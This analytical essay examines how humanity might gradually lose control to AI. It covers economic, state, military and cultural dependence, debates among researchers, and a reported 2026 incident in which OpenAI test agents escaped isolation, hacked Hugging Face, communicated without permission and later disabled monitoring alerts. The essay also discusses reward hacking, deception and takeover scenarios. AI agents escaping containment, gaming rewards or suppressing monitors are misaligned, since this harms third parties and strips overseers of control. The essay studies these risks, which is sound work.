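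In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where "doom" means the destruction of much of what humanity values. This estimate is compatible with humans losing control either two or sixty years after AI starts running the economy.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told similar stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate most gain an advantage. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that the firms are doing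 harm, and even their boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely placating them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms and cannot shut them down. The firms eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then changes the details of the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being abandoned by the firms. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives it. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant, who still arrive even if different people lead at different moments and someone wanders off for a while. On this view, fixing or closing one company would achieve little, since another would take over its role.

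He calls these his slow stories but says he does not want readers to focus on speed, and the same post also covers fast takeoffs. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate. He put 40 percentage points of it on humanity ceding control between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Control could become irrecoverable well before the last deaths, so losing it could take much less than the twenty years these dates span. These are personal estimates and cannot be derived from the production web stories.

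In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, AI gradually creates serious vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political structures. Society becomes less resilient until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups this with gradual disempowerment, but her scenario is not a takeover, because AI does not end up governing anything. The collapse could also come while people still did most of the economy's work, so there might be no period in which AI ran the economy first.

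### Would the owners stay in control?

The main objection to the economic argument comes from Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But he argues that some will still own companies, land and computer chips, and if AI earns no wages, all the income will go to these human owners. AI can invest the money for them as skilfully as it does anything else. Even if AI did earn wages, companies could produce more AI workers so easily that pay might fall to little more than the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left.

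Davidson thinks competition pushes owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision but not to give AI the proceeds, so it doesn't solve the problem with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He concludes that economic power would become highly concentrated among a small fraction of people, but that humanity as a whole would keep it.

Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than this suggests. When technology changes quickly, it is hard to own a representative share of the economy, because much of the new wealth comes from new firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights and taxes also work only while the state enforces them, so people without wages would depend heavily on the state. Davidson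 asked why they would depend on it more than people do today. Someone answering for Kulveit said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

The same reply noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary people would share in the gains. But the people allowed to invest would get richer, as Davidson pointed out, so the restriction gives little reason to expect the gains to go to AI.

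Kulveit's more basic reply is that the owner of something may have little say over it. Britain still collects customs duties in the king's name. Medieval kings had considerable control over the rates and could spend the revenue, but the present king has almost no say in either. Kulveit expects AI inside a large institution to serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge to approve whatever the AI proposes. One reader objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. If AI systems displaced shareholders the same way, the result would look more like an ordinary takeover.

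Christiano had pressed Critch on the same point in 2021. If the AI running a company really serves its shareholders, he asked, why wouldn't it tell the board that things are going badly? Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop consulting them, because consultation slowed the company down. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards would fail to agree to do so. Critch also warned against treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned". If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners want and the losses compound, a million decisions preserve practically nothing. That arithmetic assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is a strong assumption if the owners can still ask what is happening.

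Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, and that firms that looked after people could therefore survive competition from firms that did not. Critch agreed about the long run but thought that ruthless firms could gain a decisive lead early.

How fast such a lead would grow depends on how much people spend. Suppose people own 90% of the world's capital, and AI systems control the other 10% for their own purposes. Both earn the same rate of return, but the AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend part of their return each year and reinvest the rest.

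| Annual return on capital | Part of the return that people spend | Years until AI controls half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 76 |
| 30% | 60% | 15 |
| 30% | 10% | 94 |

With rapid growth, AI holds half the capital within fifteen years if people keep spending most of their returns, but takes most of a century to reach that share if they save more as growth makes them richer. Taxes on AI-controlled capital could prevent the shift. However, the illustration assumes that AI systems have already acquired the first 10%, an assumption Davidson doubts.

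*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests one way people could lose economic power without a revolt. It proposes "algorithmic corporations", companies that AI runs but identifiable people must own, so that courts can trace an AI's actions to somebody. The owner could take all the profits, but if the AI managers had goals of their own, the owner might find it worthwhile to pay them a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for those goals.

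Arbel and colleagues do not think this would disempower humanity. They argue that there is a good chance a few AI companies would otherwise keep the profits of automation. Governments could tax the algorithmic corporations and share out the money, and voters could ban AI from critical sectors. These remedies would work while governments still answered to voters, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive to voters as states stop depending on their citizens' labour.

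### AI rule or rule by a few people

If AI serves its owners faithfully, the economic argument leads more naturally to rule by a few people than to rule by AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AI able to dominate humanity gives that ability to its controllers if it does what they want. Most people could then lose all their economic influence. That would be a catastrophe for them and would fulfil much of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, but it would not be a takeover by AI, and the few people still in charge could, in principle, give power back.

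Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even after researchers learn to align AI, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in human hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, strong reasons to listen, and few other people to coordinate with. One of his co-authors found it easy to see how these leaders might still fail. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI inherit everything afterwards, and others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

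Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the story. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and the AI does not seek power but is not fully faithful either. Anyone who wants to compete has to use this AI, which spends more than 99% of what it produces on things worthless to people. He finds the story coherent but unlikely, and thinks people would let AI kill them only after many decades of cultural change.

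The AI in that story must be loyal enough never to seize power but disloyal enough to let people lose nearly everything. Davidson doubts that this mix would last long, much as Shulman doubted that the slow decline in Christiano's 2019 post could last. Companies could assign millions of AIs, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, to work on correcting the disloyalty. These AIs would have years to succeed unless they sabotaged the work, which would amount to seeking power. A long interval before people lose control therefore makes this version of AI rule harder to explain, unless the disloyalty is unusually difficult to fix or people no longer want AI that is truthful and acts in their interests.

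## How governments, armies and culture could stop depending on people

If people no longer earn wages, their savings, shares and benefits are only as safe as the state that protects them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would make the state less reliable. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and write and apply laws, but AI could do all of this instead. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

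### Taxes

Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so they gain when those citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. They also need most people to pay without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think this dependence helped make governments more responsive. If AI did most of the work, profits from AI would replace wages as the main source of tax revenue, and a government could neglect its schools without losing much revenue.

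Suppose a government taxes wages at 35% and all other income at 15%, and labour's share of output falls from 60% to 10%.

| Labour share | Tax rate on other income | Revenue, as a share of output | Part of revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 27% | 78% |
| 10% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% | 27% | 13% |

The government's revenue falls by more than a third relative to output. It can make up the loss by taxing AI profits more heavily, but then workers provide an even smaller share of its revenue. This happens only after wages have fallen a long way, so most of the change would come after AI had begun to run the economy.

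### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for governments that live on something other than their citizens' work, in most cases oil. Kulveit and colleagues mention them briefly as an example of governments that can be less responsive to their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base an argument on them in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to stop investing in people, as many oil-rich governments have.

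Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could also staff both, and it does not run out.

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), the political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research on oil and found strong evidence that it helps autocratic governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Some studies find that oil also makes existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it protects rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poorer ones.

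This weakens the comparison, because the most alarming forecast is that established democracies will stop serving their citizens. The oil research better supports the narrower claim that autocrats with plenty of AI revenue would be hard to remove.

It is also unclear how much of oil's effect comes from taxation. Ross calls the statistical support for that explanation "somewhat fragile". He also reports a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. The experiment is good evidence that paying taxes makes people more watchful, but it took place in a single rural district.

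Haber and Menaldo doubted that oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data going back to 1800 and found that changes in a country's oil wealth did not lead to changes in how democratic it was. Ross replies that the long-run level of oil wealth matters more than its fluctuations, and that foreign companies took much of the profit until oil-producing countries nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies before 1980, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely. Ross is a party to this dispute, but a separate team also found that the effect appears only after 1979.

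If Ross is right, the effect of AI money on politics will depend on who receives it. A government that took most of the profits from AI would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If private companies kept the profits, rulers would gain less independence from their citizens and the companies would gain more influence over the rulers. Ross also suggests that autocrats may need several years of high revenue to build lasting ways of buying support. If the same is true of AI revenue, a year or two between AI running the economy and humans losing control would be too short for much of this political change.

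### Norway and Oman

Norway is the best-known exception among oil producers. When oil production began in 1973, it already had a stable democracy, an effective bureaucracy and a labour movement that wanted the wealth shared widely, according to *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011). Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to excellent government and doubt that many countries could copy it.

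But Norway never stopped needing its workers. Mehlum and colleagues report that the proportion of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, partly because the state provided childcare and subsidised higher education. Net cash flow from petroleum was about 664 billion kroner in 2025, according to the Norwegian Government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). That is roughly 15% of the output of the mainland economy, which excludes the oil industry. Other taxes and social contributions came to just over 40%, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can manage an enormous windfall while it still depends on its taxpayers, but it doesn't show whether one could do so after that dependence ended.

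Autocrats can be generous too. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 per thousand births over the same period, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) attributes such differences to the threats rulers face. Oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when an organised mass movement might overthrow the central government. Separatist movements do not have this effect, because better schools and clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state. Over the 15 years after a threat to the central government appeared, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one. Rulers could choose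 repression instead, but it can fail if soldiers change sides.

This explanation accounts for Oman, but it also suggests that AI could weaken rulers' reasons to be generous. If oil-rich rulers are generous partly because they cannot fully trust their soldiers, reliable machines would remove that reason. Drago and Laine make a similar argument, adding that AI would help rulers detect threats early and that concessions made out of fear may not last. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them helps the opposition mobilise support. But this protects people only while the opposition still has a chance of winning.

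### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Security forces staffed by people limit how badly a government can mistreat the population. Soldiers and police officers have family and friends among the people they police. They can refuse an order, overthrow the government, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these checks by running surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government might then identify a protest movement and break it up before it grew large enough to matter.

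Weapons have changed the balance between rulers and ruled before. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, which let them dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated. Cheap autonomous drones might concentrate it again if a few people could command millions of them.

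A government could stop depending on its soldiers' consent without replacing all of them. Suppose a crackdown succeeds if 70% of the security forces obey, and 60% of human soldiers would refuse. An all-human force would fail, with only 40% obeying. If obedient machines made up half the force, the willing soldiers would add another 20%, which is just enough. If machines made up 70%, the crackdown would succeed even if every human soldier refused. This example leaves out the mechanics and power-station workers needed to keep the machines running, who could also walk out. Still, soldiers could lose the power to stop a crackdown by refusing well before armies are fully automated, and possibly while people still do most of the economy's work.

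Armed forces have been quick to adopt AI. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to a workforce of about three million. Little public information shows how much armed forces depend on AI, and having access to a chatbot does not mean people need it to do their work.

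In 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web reported that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

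Anthropic's conditions would have worked a little like a soldier's refusal, because someone outside the government would have ruled out certain uses of force. The government had a serious argument that a company able to alter an army's AI might also be able to disable it or turn it against the army, and that nobody elected the company. But a human army contains thousands of people who can refuse for their own reasons, while in an army that runs on one AI model, the few people who control the model could decide what the whole army will refuse to do. If the government excludes the developer, its own officials make that decision.

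The case is weak evidence that the Pentagon depends on AI. The Pentagon was willing to penalise a leading supplier, which suggests it thought it could manage without that supplier, perhaps by turning to a competitor. The case also does not suggest that officials had lost control to AI, since they were fighting for more control over it.

### Laws made and applied by people

Legal rights protect citizens only if somebody applies them. Today people draft the laws, and officials and judges use their own judgement in applying them. In the Anthropic litigation, for example, judges in two courts reached different conclusions about parallel government decisions.

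AI already helps lawyers draft contracts and analyse documents. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also draft legislation, interpret it and decide cases. Governments would have good reasons to allow this, since AI can apply rules consistently, work at any hour and does not take bribes. But laws that AI writes for other AI to apply could become too complicated for people to understand. A minister would ask AI which bill to introduce, how to word it, and what the existing law says. A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision would need AI to explain it, and so might the person reviewing the complaint.

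Competition puts less pressure on courts than on armies to replace people with AI, because a country can survive judges who take an extra month, while an army that waits for human approval may lose a battle. Parliaments could therefore require human judges and legislators without giving up much. It would be harder to ensure that those people were actually making the decisions. A judge who had to sign two hundred AI-written rulings in a morning would meet the requirement but provide little check on the AI.

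### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas, customs and stories compete to spread. Harmful ones can do well, but until now they have needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it would usually disappear with them. If AI systems also create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful one could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. AI could also test many versions of a message and keep whichever best exploits human weaknesses, leaving societies less time to learn how to resist it.

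They give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers trained later models on text that included those stories. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave much like Sydney. Sydney did little damage, and it was mostly people who made it famous, so it is only a partial example of culture that no longer depends on people.

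Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous part of the process. People notice when they cannot find work, but a change in culture changes what they want, so they may see nothing to object to. Sahoo offers no new data for this. It would also be difficult to test, because ordinary cultural change also alters what people want, so the theory needs a way to distinguish people AI has manipulated from people who have simply changed their minds.

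### When one remedy creates another problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between governments, markets and public opinion can spread harm as well as correct it. If companies stop paying wages, for instance, the state can tax them and support everyone else. But companies can also use their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

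They also argue that a remedy in one area can worsen the problem in another. Taxing AI and paying citizens an income would make up for lost wages, but people who had supported the state would now depend on it, just when it needed them less. A government that could stop their payments would have a power over them that today's governments lack. Similarly, regulating culture to protect citizens from manipulative AI would give the state more power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would make it more vulnerable to whatever was influencing them.

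The argument shows that redistribution is risky, but it does not show that it would fail. Pensioners already depend on the state without contributing much labour, and democratic governments treat many of them well. But pensioners can vote, and the state still needs the workers around them, who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how secure state support would be if everyone depended on it.

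*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes acting before governments lose interest, by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and developers usually charge for. Under a 10% tax, a developer would owe the government ten cents for every dollar it billed for tokens. Each country would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check the developers' token counts. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use or inspect the model's workings.

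The tax would apply only to AI services for final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, so a car factory that replaced its engineers with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. The sums would also be small at first. Even without the exemption, a 10% tax on OpenAI's entire annualised revenue of about $50 billion would raise $5 billion, compared with the more than $4 trillion a year that the American government collects from income and payroll taxes.

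A larger tax on AI would replace lost revenue without restoring the government's dependence on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, but they expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. Irwin and colleagues consider only the period when people are still the economy's main consumers, and set aside a later stage in which AI also does most of the consuming.

The best argument for the proposal is its timing, since Irwin and colleagues want the tax passed while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens. Irwin and colleagues overstate the danger when they list Oman among oil states where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's findings there. But Oman's case suggests that benefits are easier to keep than to win. A government would find it harder to abolish a tax that was funding an established benefit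 by 2030 than to reject one it was still considering in 2040.

### Who would command an automated state?

The comparison with rentier states explains how a few people might stop needing everyone else. It doesn't explain how those few might lose control to AI, because an oil-rich ruler commands the oil, which has no aims of its own. Obedient AI soldiers and officials would make a ruler more powerful. Drago and Laine expect people to control the most powerful organisations at least for a while, and they worry mainly about the concentration of wealth and power.

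Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe states that serve only their own survival, where even politicians cannot affect important decisions. For that to happen, rulers would have to stop needing citizens and also lose control of AI. They might come to rely on advice they could not evaluate. Rulers who overruled the machines might also fall behind competing states. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the loss of tax revenue or from soldiers who never refuse an order.

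The distinction also affects when the interval ends. If a president and a few hundred associates firmly command the AI that runs a country, humans have not irreversibly lost control, so the interval would continue, perhaps for decades, though that would reassure few people.

Concentrated power could also make an AI takeover easier. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on LessWrong that AI able to do every job in the economy must also be able to make military, chemical and biological weapons, so it would already be dangerous. A ruler who replaces unreliable soldiers with AI gives that AI control of the weapons. If the systems shared a flaw and turned against people at the same time, as in Christiano's account, there would be fewer human soldiers to stop them.

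Drago and Laine respond to the fastest forecasts in a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect AI to improve gradually, with many competing developers, and they think a shortage of capable robots will slow AI's effect on the physical world. That would give governments time to get used to relying on AI revenue. If progress is much faster, AI systems might be able to take over before many governments have begun to neglect their citizens.

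## Whether people would notice and reverse the process

If people lost control to AI over several years rather than a weekend, they would have more time to find and undo their mistakes. The extra time would make them safer only if they saw that something was wrong, agreed on what it meant, still had the power to act, and did something that worked.

Suppose a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of four steps, so it leads to a successful correction 41% of the time. A longer interval should bring more warnings, and with three independent ones the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. However, people may lose the power to act while they wait. If the chance of getting through the step where they must act falls to 40% for the second warning and 20% for the third, the chance that at least one warning succeeds is only 58%. Later warnings also don't improve the odds if the same obstacle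 would defeat them all, such as an industry rich enough to block any law.

### Grounds for expecting a correction

In his 2023 talk on takeover, Christiano was fairly optimistic that people would notice the problem. If reward hacking or deceptive alignment is a real danger, he said, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance. He also thought it very likely that some AI systems would behave bizarrely in ordinary use. An AI whose goal is only to control its own computer for thirty seconds has no reason to wait for a general revolt, so it would cause a small, local failure that people could learn from. But he would be surprised to see a warning as plain as AI taking over a whole country, and people would need some imagination to connect milder failures to a catastrophe.

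Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader case based on how societies have responded to earlier technologies. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her hypothesis of accumulating damage, include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People in their scenarios lose jobs and influence without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may organise better than the Luddites did, since many of them will be highly skilled professionals.

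The Luddites are good evidence that people notice and act, but the looms stayed, so they are poor evidence that people succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. A country that kept people in important jobs would preserve their skills and give other countries a point of comparison. That could help against a gradual decline if the country could withstand competition from those that automated faster. It would help much less against the revolt Christiano describes, since AI systems that seized power elsewhere could ignore the country's labour laws.

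Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the expected AI exists, so a widely believed forecast of disaster might prevent it. He allows that people may ignore the warnings, and that a government could entrench the existing order for decades by suppressing an uprising. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they often have before. The processes he describes may take years or decades, which is slow compared with an interval of a year or two.

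Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", citing corporate influence and competitive pressure. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resistance would be strong enough, and neither measures how strong it would be. Jedlička's historical cases do make it hard to believe that nobody would resist.

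### Why people might see the problem and carry on

Each decision to delegate work to AI can be good for the person who makes it. A manager who replaces ten clerks with AI can measure the saving within a year. Her contribution to society's dependence on AI is too small to measure, and most of the harm falls on other people.

Meanwhile, going back to human workers gets harder. Suppose a tax office with 1,000 trained staff replaces 100 of them with AI every year. To reverse this, it has to train new people, which takes three years, and each remaining expert can teach only two at a time.

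| Years of replacement | Trained staff left | Years needed to get back to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 3 |
| 7 | 300 | 6 |
| 9 | 100 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | nobody left to teach |

Suppose an office replaces its staff with AI in ten equal cuts, each saving the same amount of money. The tenth cut removes the last people who know how to do the work. If former staff do not come back, the office would have to train recruits to reverse the process. AI could teach them, but the office would then depend on AI to rebuild its human workforce.

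Even so, people can depend on AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain separately why people could no longer use these to reverse the process. The tax office, for example, could still reverse course after seven years if someone were willing to pay for six years of training.

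Christiano doubted that people would be willing to stop. He suggested in 2023 that they would not give up on language models even if a chatbot threatened to kill a user's family over a bad rating, though he said he would love to be wrong. He hoped mild evidence would be enough to make developers stop, but he thought they would need either a great deal of will or a fairly extreme demonstration.

Correcting the failures that people notice can also hide the ones they miss. Suppose an AI has ten dangerous tendencies, tests reveal eight of them, and developers train those eight away. The tests then find nothing, even though two remain. Christiano calls this overfitting to the problems people can correct. He worries that an AI might learn from it that only very large misbehaviour is worth attempting. He hopes that if AI ever did take over a country, developers would not just add the episode to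 their training data as another example of what not to do.

Years without an incident could therefore mean either that training has worked or that it has removed the warning signs without removing the danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world.

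| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, traces the intrusion to them and says so publicly |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of its next model, Astra |
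| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches Astra |
| 23 September | Two members of Congress unveil a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign of trouble and OpenAI's decision to begin halting the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a June alert that staff traced to agents communicating with one another without permission, though they decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the people leading the response to another security problem did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI estimated that its software for detecting signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to these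 tests.

According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the source. The people who first saw the problem either could not have stopped it or did not realise how serious it was. Outsiders saw even less. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

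### What people thought it meant

OpenAI presented the incident as evidence that capable AI agents can now do dangerous things that nobody directed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

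Several security specialists also thought "rogue" was the wrong word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the AI had done what it was asked and had found a way to cheat. Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, said in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to keep going. Julie Nicholson, of the IT company Advania UK, was more worried by the AI's behaviour, particularly its readiness to deceive people.

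Both views could be true, since OpenAI could have been careless with a system that was also badly misaligned, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who blames the test environment will want better isolation and a fine, while someone who blames the way developers train AI will doubt that any environment can contain the next model. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the state seemed to be singling out one company for a challenge every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic and Meta had also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, which makes OpenAI look less unusual but the problem look more serious.

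The incident supports part of Christiano's forecast. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. This is reward hacking, one of the two motives for takeover that Christiano described. The agents were trying to get a better test result, and nothing suggests that they wanted lasting power. OpenAI also reports that some agents judged the attack wrong and declined to join it, but the others went ahead. The incident provides much less evidence about deceptive alignment, because an AI that was behaving well only until it could take over would have had little reason to take part.

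### Whether deployment slowed

OpenAI acted faster than any government. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind for longer. It also required much more monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so the same chips would do about a sixth less work.

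The incident was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

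*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a good sign. She argued that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it voluntarily or are forced to. The article also warned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

They did not delay Astra for long. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, six weeks after announcing the break-in, first to a limited group of organisations. Paying customers were to get it within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that it was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, although only trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities. By November, outside researchers were testing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.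 OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

The pause barely affected existing products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. This greatly limits what the pause can show about a later period when AI runs most of the economy. OpenAI lost some research time, but no hospital or bank had to manage without AI. If AI ran payments, power grids and armies, switching it off for two weeks could itself be a disaster.

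It is also unclear how well the remedies worked. OpenAI built a new test based on the incident to measure whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards it has in public use, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large improvement on a kind of failure OpenAI had already caught. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Monitoring was one of the main remedies, but in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable it and suppress its alerts, as Boone reports from Bonta's lawsuit.

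### The political response

State governments began by demanding information. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in August that its inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk to their states. Alabama issued a subpoena the same month, and California announced its own investigation in September.

California's lawsuit asks a court to order OpenAI to end the practices Bonta considers unlawful and to surrender any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be about $400,000, which OpenAI takes in roughly every four minutes. A court could instead count violations by the number of people misled, which would make the total far higher. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models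 would probably matter more than the fine.

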